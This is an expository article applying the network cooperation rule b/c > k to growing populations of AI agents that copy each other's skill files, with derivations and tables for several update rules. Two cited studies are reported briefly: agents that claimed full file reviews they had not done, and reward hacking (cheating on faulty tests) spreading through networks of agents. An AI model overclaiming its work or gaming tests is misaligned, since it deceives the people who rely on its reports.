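# Does the benefit-to-cost rule for cooperation on networks hold for growing populations of AI agents that copy one another?

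## The game, the network and the rule

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy, or descend from, the ones that do well. Cooperation is hard to explain in this theory because individuals that help others at a cost to themselves do worse than those that accept help and give none. Helping should therefore die out, yet it is common in nature and in human society. Part of the explanation is who interacts with whom. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues showed in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that selection can favour cooperation on a fixed network if the benefit of a helpful act, b, divided by its cost, c, exceeds the average number of neighbours, k (b/c > k). The players in this theory may be animals, people who imitate their friends, or AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that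 carry out tasks with little human direction and can copy one another's working methods.

### The donation game

The donation game can be illustrated with a population of AI coding agents, each linked to a few others. An agent can check a linked agent's finished work at a cost c in computing. The check saves the other agent a larger amount, b, because a mistake takes less computing to repair early than late. A cooperator checks the work of all its neighbours. A defector checks nobody's work but accepts any checks its neighbours provide.

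AI agents already do this kind of checking. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had an agent from one company review work just finished by an agent from another, with each review drawing on a separate, limited allowance. Eight of 20 reviews found a problem that mattered. The cost, c, depended heavily on who reviewed whom. When Claude reviewed Codex, the median review took 117.5 seconds, compared with 77.7 seconds for the work itself. When Codex reviewed Claude, the review took 24.7 seconds and the work 282.9. Seconds only roughly measure compute, and Xu and Chen did not measure how much the findings saved, so b is harder to estimate than c. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) provides some evidence that b is positive, since it found that groups of agents with a verification step contain errors better than agents working independently.

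Defection also has a counterpart among real AI agents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and found that in 67.9% of runs they did not open every file. Of the reports on those incomplete runs, 80.4% either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The donation game doesn't allow such partial effort, since an agent bears either the full cost c or none of it, but the temptation to avoid the cost is the same.

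A cooperator incurs a cost c for each of its k neighbours, whatever they do, and receives b from each neighbour that cooperates. With i cooperating neighbours it scores bi − ck, while a defector with j cooperating neighbours scores bj. For example, if a check costs 1 and saves the neighbour 5, and every agent has four neighbours, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours scores 10 − 4 = 6. A defector in the same position scores 10 because it makes no checks.

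With just two agents, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, so both are better off cooperating than defecting together.

### Why defectors win when everyone meets everyone

Suppose first that there is no network and every agent is equally likely to deal with every other. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the average payoffs in a population of N agents, i of them cooperators:

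- cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- defector: bi/(N − 1)

The cooperator's formula has i − 1 instead of i because a cooperator cannot check its own work. Subtracting the cooperator's payoff from the defector's gives c + b/(N − 1). This difference does not depend on i, so the defector stays ahead by the same amount however many agents cooperate.

With 100 agents, half of them cooperators, and the same costs as before, a cooperator's payoff averages about 1.47 and a defector's about 2.53. Agents that copy more successful agents will therefore drift towards defection, which lowers the population's average payoff. That average is (b − c)i/N, which is 4 when everyone cooperates, 2 when half do and 0 when nobody does.

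### Neighbours, fitness and copying

A network changes this because the agents near a cooperator can differ from the agents near a defector. An agent's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. In the 2006 model, the links determine both who checks whose work and who can copy whom. The case where everyone meets everyone is a network with every possible link.

Payoffs matter only through their effect on copying. Ohtsuki and colleagues turn an agent's payoff P into a fitness of 1 − w + wP, where w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. At w = 1, fitness equals the payoff. Under weak selection, w is close to 0, so every agent has a fitness near 1 and the game has only a small effect on which agents are copied. The justification is that the game is one of many things that contribute to success. For example, someone choosing which coding agent to duplicate will look at its speed,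 price and code quality, and may give little weight to the compute it spends on other agents' work.

Agents copy one another by death-birth updating. At each step, one agent is chosen at random for removal, regardless of its score. One of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, then fills the empty place with a copy of its own strategy. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the same step describes learning: a random individual decides to change its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring fitter neighbours. The threshold rises if the individual's own score also affects the update. An AI agent's strategy can be a document. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, study agents that work from skill files, which are written procedures that one agent can copy from another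 without any change to the underlying model.

Under weak selection, payoffs have little effect on which strategy is copied. Suppose an agent disappears, and its four neighbours are two cooperators with payoffs of 6 and two defectors with payoffs of 10. At w = 0.01, each cooperator has a fitness of 1.05 and each defector 1.09, so a cooperator fills the place 49% of the time. At w = 1, it does so 37.5% of the time. Even at w = 1 copying is noisy, and worse strategies often win. Under exact copying, where the better-scoring strategy always wins, a cooperator would never fill the place.

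### What the rule states

If a population of fixed size has two strategies and no new strategies enter, copying eventually leaves every agent with the same one. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads to the whole population from a single agent, placed at random among agents using the other strategy. If payoffs made no difference, each of the N agents would be equally likely to be the source of the final strategy, so this probability would be 1/N. Selection favours a strategy if its fixation probability is above 1/N.

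Write ρC for the fixation probability of a lone cooperator among defectors and ρD for that of a lone defector among cooperators. In the supplement to their paper, Ohtsuki and colleagues state the result for death-birth updating, weak selection and a population much larger than k:

- if b/c > k, then ρC > 1/N > ρD
- if b/c < k, then ρC < 1/N < ρD

So with four neighbours per agent, a check has to save more than four times what it costs. Fewer links make cooperation easier.

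The rule can "favour" cooperation while raising a lone cooperator's chance of taking over only slightly. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, w = 0.01, and checks that cost 1 and save 5, the approximation in the supplement gives a chance of about 1.5%, compared with 1% if payoffs did not matter. The cooperator will still almost certainly disappear, but over many such attempts, cooperators would take over about one and a half times as often.

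The mathematical derivation covers only networks in which every agent has the same degree, and it is an approximation that ignores closed loops of links. For other networks, k is the average degree and the support for the rule comes from simulations. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500 on rings, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks (where a few members have very many links), with average degrees from 2 to 10, and estimated each fixation probability from a million runs. The results agreed well with the rule, but b/c > k was "necessary but not sufficient" because cooperators needed a ratio somewhat above k. The gap between k and the ratio they needed was smaller in the larger population and largest on uneven networks with an average degree of 10.

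Eight of the 20 reviews that Xu and Chen recorded found something useful. At that rate, the average saving per review is 40% of what a useful finding saves, so a useful finding has to save more than ten times the cost of a review to clear a threshold of 4. The sample is small, and across the 95% interval for the share of useful reviews (19.1% to 63.9%), the required saving ranges from about 21 times the cost down to about 6. Finding a bug that would have reached customers may well save that much, but finding a missing test probably doesn't.

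### The assumptions, and which of them fail

The result rests on six assumptions:

- The network is fixed, and nobody joins or leaves.
- The population is much larger than k.
- Selection is weak.
- Strategies are unconditional: a cooperator helps every neighbour, and a defector helps none, whatever the neighbours do.
- The process starts from one mutant, a single agent with the other strategy.
- Agents copy only from their neighbours.

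The rule assumes a large population, and this is the only one of its assumptions that growth makes safer. In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), Taylor, Day and Wild derived the threshold for finite populations on highly symmetrical networks as b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). With three neighbours each, 36 agents need a ratio above 3.4 and ten agents need one above 6. Their analysis also implies that when every agent has links to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough. A small, densely connected team of agents is therefore poorly suited to this kind of cooperation. Adding members lowers the threshold towards k, provided the number of links per agent does not also rise.

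Theorists assume that cooperation starts from one mutant because, if new strategies are rare, the population will have settled on one before the next appears. An operator who installs fifty cooperating agents in one afternoon violates that assumption. But Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, report that the threshold is the same when any number n of cooperators start in random positions, with n/N as the benchmark. Deliberate placement can lower the threshold in small networks but hardly matters in large ones. The result does not cover agents that keep arriving.

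Growing populations are a serious possibility for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. A screenshot of its homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million. These are the platform's own counts, and it did little to verify that an account belonged to an agent. Price and colleagues found only 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first twelve days, and half of the accounts they could track were active for less than two and a half minutes. Attention was extremely unequal, and early arrivals collected far more upvotes, although they also had longer to do so. The accounts on Moltbook were not playing a donation game, but a network that changes this much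 can't usefully be treated as fixed.

Growth also makes the benchmark 1/N unreliable, because it assumes a fixed population size N. If defectors keep joining, cooperators never take over completely, so it makes more sense to measure their share of the population over time.

Weak selection is harder to judge because the evidence on AI agents is mixed. In one experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents chose repeatedly among 25 options of unknown value and could look at what their peers had chosen. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, the option an agent copied was better than the best it had found alone in 93.2% of comparable cases, which looks much closer to always copying a better option than to a coin toss. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, put sixteen agents on networks with three neighbours each and found that copying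 had little to do with how well the neighbour was scoring. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates of viral templates, which shows that agents reproduce text word for word but not that they pick the most successful text. Some modellers choose the strength of selection themselves. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has 512 simulated users imitate more successful peers under moderate selection.

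Real agents are also unlikely to help, or refuse to help, unconditionally. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the recent code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated on a faulty test. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they didn't. Cheating on a test is different from refusing to check a neighbour's work, but agents that respond this readily to what they see and read may well help only some neighbours, or stop helping when they no longer receive help, and the 2006 model doesn't include such strategies.

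The last assumption, that agents copy only from neighbours, depends on how people set the system up. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a bankrupt agent's replacement got an altered version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors, wherever in the population that survivor was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that developers, consumers and regulators, none of whom is a neighbour in the network, influence which models get used, banned or copied. Cooperators gain on a network only if their copies tend to land next to other cooperators, and copying the top earners from anywhere in the population scatters those copies.

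For a growing population of AI agents, b/c > k is therefore a hypothesis. The first two departures from the 2006 model to test, separately and then together, are copying that follows success closely and a steady supply of newcomers that mostly defect. These newcomers could hurt cooperation because a defector that links to a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and gives nothing back, while one that links to another defector leaves that defector's payoff unchanged.

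## Why the threshold equals the number of neighbours

Whether b/c > k still holds with closer copying or a stream of newcomers depends on why the threshold is k. A cooperator gives up ck whatever its neighbours do, so it can keep up with a defector only if it receives more help. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that when copying is nearly random, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, not counting the place the two are competing for. That extra neighbour provides b, so b must exceed ck for the cooperator to do better, which gives b/c > k.

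### One more cooperating neighbour

The calculation uses pair approximation. Tracking every agent's strategy is impractical on most networks, because the copies of a single cooperator usually break up into many scattered clusters. Pair approximation tracks only two quantities: the share of cooperators in the population, p, and the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, written qC|C. These two determine qC|D, the chance that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. The method ignores any pattern larger than a pair. According to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), it requires an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every agent, and no triangles of linked agents.

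Suppose first that payoffs have no effect on copying (w = 0). A random agent disappears, and a random neighbour fills the place with a copy of itself. The number of links between cooperators changes only if the place changes strategy, which can happen in two ways:

- A cooperator replaces a defector. The copy has one cooperating neighbour for certain, the agent that it came from. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours used to be next to a defector, so each cooperates with probability qC|D. The network gains 1 + (k − 1)qC|D links between cooperators.
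- A defector replaces a cooperator. The neighbour that supplied the copy is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 cooperates with probability qC|C. The network loses (k − 1)qC|C links between cooperators.

Without payoffs, both replacements are equally frequent, since in each case one end of a link between a cooperator and a defector copies itself over the other end. Cooperators therefore become more clustered while the gain exceeds the loss and less clustered while it falls short. The clustering settles when the two are equal:

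(k − 1)(qC|C − qC|D) = 1

The 1 is the agent that supplied the copy. Every copy starts out next to its source, which is enough to give cooperators more cooperating neighbours, on average, than defectors have. The difference qC|C − qC|D, called assortment, equals 1/(k − 1) here, however common cooperators are. With four neighbours each and half the population cooperating, qC|C is 2/3 and qC|D is 1/3. Among three of its neighbours, a cooperator then has two cooperators on average and a defector has one. If a tenth of the population cooperates, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2.

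### The contest for an empty place

Now let payoffs matter slightly. An agent disappears, and a cooperator and a defector are among the neighbours competing for its place. If the lost agent cooperated, it helped both of them equally, so its help cancels out and only their other k − 1 neighbours can separate them. The cooperator still bears the cost of helping all k. Their average payoffs are:

- cooperator: b(k − 1)qC|C − ck
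- defector: b(k − 1)qC|D

The cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b(k − 1)(qC|C − qC|D) − ck, where b is the benefit of cooperation, c is its cost and k is the number of neighbours. The terms qC|C and qC|D are the probabilities that a neighbour of a cooperator and a neighbour of a defector, respectively, are cooperators. Since (k − 1)(qC|C − qC|D) equals 1, the difference in payoff is b − ck, which is positive if b/c > k.

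In the coding-agent example, each agent has four neighbours, half the agents cooperate, and each check costs 1 to carry out. The cooperator receives two checks and carries out four, while the defector receives one and carries out none. If a check saves 5, the cooperator scores 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and the defector 5. If it saves 3, the cooperator scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and the defector 3. If it saves 4, they tie. The cooperator therefore scores higher only when the one extra check it receives saves more than the total cost of the four it carries out.

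The lead b − ck does not depend on p, so selection pushes in the same direction whether cooperators are rare or common. For the donation game, the formula for the fixation probability in the supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues reduces to

ρC ≈ 1/N + w(N − 1)(b − ck)/(2N)

With 100 agents and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator has a 1.5% chance of taking over when a check saves 5, but about a 0.5% chance when it saves 3.

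### The exact calculation on a ring

The formulas from pair approximation break down when k = 2, but *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) gives an exact solution for the ring, a simple network where each agent has one neighbour on either side. A copy can appear only next to its source, so the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken block, and strategies change only at its two ends.

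On a ring, one end of a long block of cooperators has cooperators C2 and C1 followed by defectors D1 and D2. If D1 disappears, C1 and D2 compete for its place. C1 receives b from C2 and pays 2c, while D2 receives nothing. If C1 disappears instead, C2 and D1 compete. Leaving out the help that both got from C1, C2 scores b − 2c and D1 scores 0. In both cases the difference in the cooperator's favour is b − 2c, so the block tends to grow if b/c > 2. This is the same rule with k = 2, except that here the competing cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, rather than one more on average.

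A takeover by cooperators is harder near its beginning and end, because a lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbour and the last defector has two cooperating neighbours. With these effects included, Ohtsuki and Nowak's exact threshold for N agents under weak selection is 2 + 4/(N − 4), which is 2.67 for ten agents and 2.04 for 100.

### Why the derivation needs noise

The calculation of the extra cooperating neighbour left out payoffs. Nearly random copying builds the clusters, and selection only changes the shares of the two strategies afterwards. This separation works when selection is weak (small w), because the clusters settle before payoffs have had much effect. In the equations of Ohtsuki and colleagues, clustering settles at a rate that hardly depends on w, while payoffs change the overall share of cooperators at a rate proportional to w.

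Copying is nearly all chance, and selection biases it only slightly. In the example where a check saves 5, w = 0.01 turns a cooperator's score of 6 and a defector's score of 5 into fitnesses of 1.05 and 1.04. If two cooperators and two defectors with these fitnesses compete for a place, a cooperator gets it 50.24% of the time. If a check saves only 3, a cooperator gets it 49.75% of the time. The direction of this bias, which is about a quarter of a percentage point in each case, determines which strategy selection favours.

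If payoffs strongly influenced copying, they would also influence which agents end up next to each other. Assortment could then be higher or lower than 1/(k − 1), and the derivation does not determine which. Exact copying removes all the noise, so the argument for b/c > k does not apply.

Even a moderate increase in the strength of selection can change the kind of outcome a population reaches. Wang and colleagues show this with 10,000 agents playing a related game on a square lattice, starting from a random arrangement. At a selection strength of 0.01, the strategies drift almost at random and one of them soon takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist side by side, and their shares keep fluctuating. The rule b/c > k concerns the probability of fixation, which is of little use for predicting how much cooperation to expect when both strategies persist.

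Thresholds calculated for vanishingly weak selection can also hold when selection is somewhat stronger. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) simulated four kinds of random network with 100 agents, setting the cost of cooperating at 2.5% of fitness. Their weak-selection thresholds remained highly accurate. Taylor and colleagues set the cost at 10% of fitness in networks of 6 to 20 agents with three neighbours each, and their weak-selection formula still predicted when cooperation would spread. In both tests, agents copied neighbours in proportion to fitness, so they often copied a lower-scoring neighbour.

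Allen and colleagues point out that no general formula or fast algorithm can determine which strategy wins at every selection strength and on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. This is one reason theorists have so few results for strong selection. Beyond weak selection, researchers rely mostly on simulations and special cases.

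### Why small populations need a higher ratio

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population without triangles, and no real network of agents meets either condition. Allen and colleagues derive the threshold without either assumption. Under death-birth updating, an agent competes with agents two steps away to fill the place of a shared neighbour that dies. Cooperation is favoured if a cooperator earns more, averaged over the whole process, than a random agent two steps away.

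To find out how often two agents share a strategy, Allen and colleagues trace the copying backwards, from each agent to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour which that one copied, and so on. Without selection, each trace is a random walk on the network. Once two traces meet, the agents have a common source. Let tₙ be the average time that the traces take to meet if the agents are n random steps apart. Allen and colleagues prove that this is also the expected time that the two agents spend with different strategies. Their condition for cooperation is

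b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂

The left side is the extra help that a cooperator receives compared with a competitor two steps away. Measured from the cooperator, its own helpers are one step away and the competitor's helpers are three steps away. The right side is the extra cost that the cooperator pays compared with the competitor, which sometimes cooperates too.

If every agent has k neighbours, the times follow from t₀ = 0 and the relation tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + Nrₙ − 1, for n up to 2, where rₙ is the chance that a random walk of n steps ends where it began. A walk of no steps is always at its starting point, so r₀ = 1. A walk of one step never is, so r₁ = 0. A walk of two steps returns only by going straight back, so r₂ = 1/k. This gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, and the condition becomes

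b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

This is equivalent to Taylor and colleagues' formula, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which approaches k as N grows. The derivation also gives k a second meaning. If an agent picks a neighbour at random and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours at random, the chance that it picks the first agent back is 1/k.

Triangles let a three-step walk return to its start, but r₃ does not enter the threshold, so a lattice full of triangles has the same threshold as a triangle-free network with the same N and k. Taylor and colleagues had derived the formula only for highly symmetrical networks. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved it for every connected network whose agents all have the same number of neighbours. Chen describes the pair-approximation argument as "clever, but nonrigorous", and the proof confirms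 its threshold for large populations. The two methods give slightly different fixation probabilities. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, b/c = 5 and w = 0.01, Chen's formula gives a lone cooperator a 1.34% chance of taking over, compared with 1.5% from pair approximation.

The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs in populations of three sizes.

| Neighbours per agent (k) | 20 agents | 100 agents | 500 agents |
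|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 13.50 | 6.68 | 6.12 |
| 8 | 36.00 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | no ratio is enough | 12.25 | 10.38 |

The correction is small when agents have few neighbours and grows as each agent is linked to more of the population. With 20 agents and ten neighbours each, t₃ equals t₁. A cooperator then receives no more help than its competitors do, so raising b makes no difference.

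### The original simulations

The correction helps to explain why cooperators needed a ratio somewhat above k in the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues. They used five types of network, and every agent had the same number of neighbours in three of them, which were rings, lattices and one of the two kinds of random network. Each run began with one cooperator in a random place, with w = 0.01, and continued until only one strategy was left. They built a new network after every 1,000 runs so that one unusual network could not distort a result.

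Each estimate needed a million runs because the effects are small. If the true chance of a takeover is 1%, a million runs give a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 runs it would be about 0.3 points, too large to locate the threshold.

On networks where every agent has k neighbours, the finite-population formula puts the threshold above k for every finite population where cooperation is possible, so b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient. With k = 10, the threshold is 12.25 for 100 agents and 10.38 for 500, which is consistent with the rule fitting better in the larger population. The formula does not cover the networks where the number of neighbours varies, which fitted the rule least well.

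### The parallel with Hamilton's rule

In evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping a relative if b/c > 1/r, where r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the benefit of helping a sibling must be more than twice the cost. Ohtsuki and colleagues note the "beautiful similarity" between this rule and b/c > k, in which 1/k takes the place of r. They suggest that the fewer neighbours an agent has, the more closely its fate is tied to theirs.

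The rule b/c > k parallels Hamilton's rule because copies on a network stay near their source. Neighbours are therefore relatives in the sense that they are more likely than random pairs to have got their strategy from the same agent. This holds whether the strategy is a gene or a skill file. Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter derive both b/c > k and its finite-population form from the theory behind Hamilton's rule in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*.

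But 1/k is not the relatedness between neighbours. Grafen's *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* calculates relatedness on the ring. Its scale sets an agent's relatedness to itself at 1 and the population average at 0. Immediate neighbours have a relatedness of (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is 0.94 for 100 agents. Using this value directly in Hamilton's rule would give a threshold of about 1.06 instead of 2.

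The missing factor comes from competition. Suppose an agent on the ring helps its left and right neighbours. The help raises the left neighbour's chance of filling an empty place on either side of it. In the helper's own place, the left neighbour competes with the right neighbour, which received the same help, so the help cancels out. The help gives the left neighbour an advantage only in the place on its far side. Half the benefit is therefore lost, so b has to exceed 2c. Hamilton's rule holds on the ring, but only if b and c are first converted from points in the game into effects on the expected number of copies.

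Grafen's reading is more convincing, because relatedness alone cannot explain the threshold. On the same ring, with the same relatedness between neighbours, a different order of copying leaves cooperators at a disadvantage however large b is. Whether cooperation is favoured depends on how closely related an agent is to those it helps, compared with how closely related it is to those that lose places as a result.

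Lehmann and colleagues show how much the threshold depends on replacing agents one at a time. On a very large ring where each agent keeps its place with probability s at every step, the threshold is 1 + 1/√s. It is close to 2 if almost all agents stay, 3 if a quarter do, and infinite if all are replaced at once. The extra cooperating neighbour in the original derivation is the agent that supplied the copy, and if all agents change together, that agent may no longer be there with the same strategy. An operator who let every coding agent in a ring copy its neighbours' skill files at the same moment would therefore remove the network's advantage for cooperators, even if the copying were noisy and no new agents joined.

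## How agents copy, and whom they copy

The threshold k applies to death-birth updating, in which agents leave at random and their neighbours compete for the empty places. AI agents can change strategy in other ways, for example by comparing their results with a neighbour's or by taking a prompt from a shared library. Even with weak selection and a fixed network, some of these methods raise the threshold, and others put cooperators at a disadvantage no matter how large the benefit is.

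### Four update rules

Three alternatives to death-birth updating are common in the literature:

- Imitation updating: a random agent keeps its own strategy or takes a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness.
- Birth-death updating: agents across the whole population compete, in proportion to fitness, for the chance to copy themselves, and the winner's copy replaces a random neighbour.
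- Pairwise comparison: a random agent compares its payoff with one random neighbour's and switches to that neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference.

In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues gave the condition b/c > k, along with results for imitation and birth-death updating. In *Games on graphs*, Allen and Nowak (2014) derived exact conditions for all four rules on highly symmetrical networks. In the table, "none" means that selection favours defectors at every benefit-to-cost ratio.

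| Update rule | A way to update an AI agent | Threshold in a large population | Threshold for 100 agents with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | An operator retires an agent on a schedule and replaces it with a copy of one of its neighbours | k | 4.26 |
| Imitation | An agent weighs its own prompt against those of all its neighbours | k + 2 | 6.56 |
| Birth-death | A successful agent's prompt overwrites a random neighbour's | none | none |
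| Pairwise comparison | An agent compares results with one random neighbour and may take its prompt | none | none |

Imitation updating only roughly describes an agent that keeps its prompt unless a peer does better. Such an agent is an exact copier because it would never take a worse prompt, whereas agents under imitation updating with weak selection take worse prompts almost as often as better ones.

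Including an agent's own score in the comparison can turn an advantage for cooperators into a disadvantage. In the earlier example of 100 agents with four neighbours each, a lone cooperator would have a 1% chance of taking over if payoffs did not matter. Chen's formulas give a chance of 1.34% under death-birth updating, but about 0.44% under imitation updating, which includes the agent's own score.

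In *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the same thresholds determine whether a small, scattered fraction of cooperators spreads through a very large population of defectors and whether scattered defectors die out among cooperators.

### Whose scores enter the contest

Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of the agent that left compete to fill its place. A cooperator among them has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does, which gives it a payoff lead of b − ck.

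Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator and the defector being compared are neighbours. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help on average. Only the cooperator helps its k neighbours, at a cost of c each, so its average payoff is ck lower than the defector's.

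In the example where half the agents cooperate and checks cost 1 and save 5, the cooperator still scores 6. The defector now receives two checks instead of one, because its competitor is also its neighbour, and scores 10. If a check saved 50, the scores would be 96 and 100. A larger benefit raises both scores equally, so the cooperator stays 4 points behind.

Birth-death updating leads to the same contest between direct neighbours. A cooperator spreads by copying itself over a neighbouring defector and is replaced if that defector copies itself first, so the outcome again depends on their two scores.

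Allen and Nowak make this exact. Under both rules, selection favours cooperation only if a cooperator earns more, on average, than its own neighbours do. In a population of N agents that condition is

−c(N − 1) − b > 0

which is impossible when b and c are positive. Increasing b even makes matters slightly worse, because a cooperator's neighbours always have at least one cooperating neighbour. Placing the first cooperators cleverly doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues show that, on networks where all agents have equally many neighbours, birth-death updating never favours cooperation from any starting arrangement.

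Under imitation updating, an agent's neighbours compete with one another for its place, as they do for an empty one, but they also compete with the agent's own strategy. In Allen and Nowak's condition, a cooperator has to earn more than a weighted average of other agents' payoffs. Its neighbours have a weight of 2/(k + 2), and agents two steps away have a weight of k/(k + 2). The neighbours' weight has a 2 in the numerator because the cooperator competes with a neighbour in two contests, one for its own place and one for the neighbour's.

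The threshold follows from the payoff differences already calculated. In a large population, the cooperator's lead is proportional to b − ck against agents two steps away and to −ck against its neighbours. Weighting these by k and 2 gives

k(b − ck) − 2ck > 0

and dividing by k gives b > (k + 2)c.

Ohtsuki and colleagues get the same number by drawing a loop from every agent back to itself, because an agent that can keep its strategy is in effect one of the agents it can copy. Both ends of the loop attach to the same agent, so the loop adds 2 to that agent's number of links.

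### The threshold of 4 on a ring

With k = 2, imitation updating should have a threshold of 4, and a direct calculation confirms it. At the end of a long block of cooperators, with C2 and C1 followed by defectors D1 and D2 as before, the payoffs are:

- C2: 2b − 2c, from two cooperating neighbours
- C1: b − 2c, from one
- D1: b, from one
- D2: 0

The block grows if D1 updates and takes C1's strategy. The candidates are C1, D1 itself and D2, and C1's chance is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the three. When w is small, a candidate's chance is about 1/3 plus w/3 times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average of the three. That average is (2b − 2c)/3, so

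chance that D1 switches ≈ 1/3 + w(b − 4c)/9

The block shrinks if C1 updates and takes D1's strategy. The candidates are now C2, C1 itself and D1, with an average payoff of (4b − 4c)/3, so

chance that C1 switches ≈ 1/3 − w(b − 4c)/9

D1 and C1 are equally likely to be the agent that updates, so the block tends to grow if b/c > 4 and shrink if b/c < 4.

If a check costs 1 and saves 3, with w = 0.01, D1 switches 33.22% of the time and C1 33.44% of the time, so the block tends to shrink. Under death-birth updating, where a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 is enough, the same block would tend to grow. The results differ because of D1's own score, which includes the benefit of a check from C1. That score makes D1 more likely to keep its strategy under imitation updating, but it has no effect under death-birth updating because D1 is removed before its replacement is chosen.

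### Removing agents at random or by score

Retiring the worst-scoring agents has the opposite effect on cooperation from death-birth updating, although the two can look alike. Allen and Nowak analyse a version of this policy in which agents with lower fitness are more likely to leave and a random neighbour fills the place, and they find that selection never favours cooperation. They also analyse a version of birth-death updating in which a random agent copies itself over one of its neighbours, and low-scoring neighbours are more likely to be replaced. That version has the same threshold as death-birth updating.

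Whether cooperation can succeed depends on the step at which scores count. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, conclude that it can succeed only when "a random step is followed by a selective step". If an agent leaves at random, its neighbours compete to fill its place, and most of them are two links apart. If a low score makes an agent leave, the agent is in effect competing for survival with the neighbours that could replace it, including any defectors it helps.

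Many operators would use scores to decide both which agents to retire and which to copy. Under weak selection, the two effects add. If scores matter equally at both steps, the cooperator's lead is proportional to (b − ck) − ck, so the threshold for b/c doubles from k to 2k. With four neighbours, a check would then have to save more than eight times its cost. Retiring agents by age and using scores only to choose which agent to copy would bring the threshold back to four.

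### Comparing with only some neighbours

Reading a neighbour's records takes computation, so an agent may look at only a few neighbours before it updates its strategy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) model this case in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*. A randomly chosen agent looks at a random sample of s of its k neighbours. It gives its own fitness a weight θ and divides the remaining 1 − θ equally among the sampled neighbours. It then keeps its own strategy or copies a sampled neighbour's, with probability proportional to weighted fitness.

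Three of the rules above are special cases:

- death-birth updating: s = k and θ = 0
- imitation updating: s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1)
- pairwise comparison: s = 1 and θ = 1/2

The formula by Wang and colleagues gives these thresholds for a large population in which every agent has four neighbours.

| Neighbours sampled (s) | Own score ignored | Own score counted like a neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | payoffs have no effect | none |
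| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

An agent that ignores its own score needs to compare only two neighbours for the original threshold to apply. If it looks at just one, it has nothing to compare and copies at random. Looking at more than two doesn't change the threshold, because the agents being compared are still all neighbours of the agent that copies.

If an agent gives its own score the same weight as each sampled neighbour's, the benefit-to-cost threshold in a large population is k + 2(k − 1)/(s − 1), where k is the number of neighbours each agent has and s is the number it samples. Sampling more neighbours lowers the threshold because a larger share of the competition is then between agents two steps apart. If an agent samples only one neighbour, the two direct neighbours compete only with each other, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

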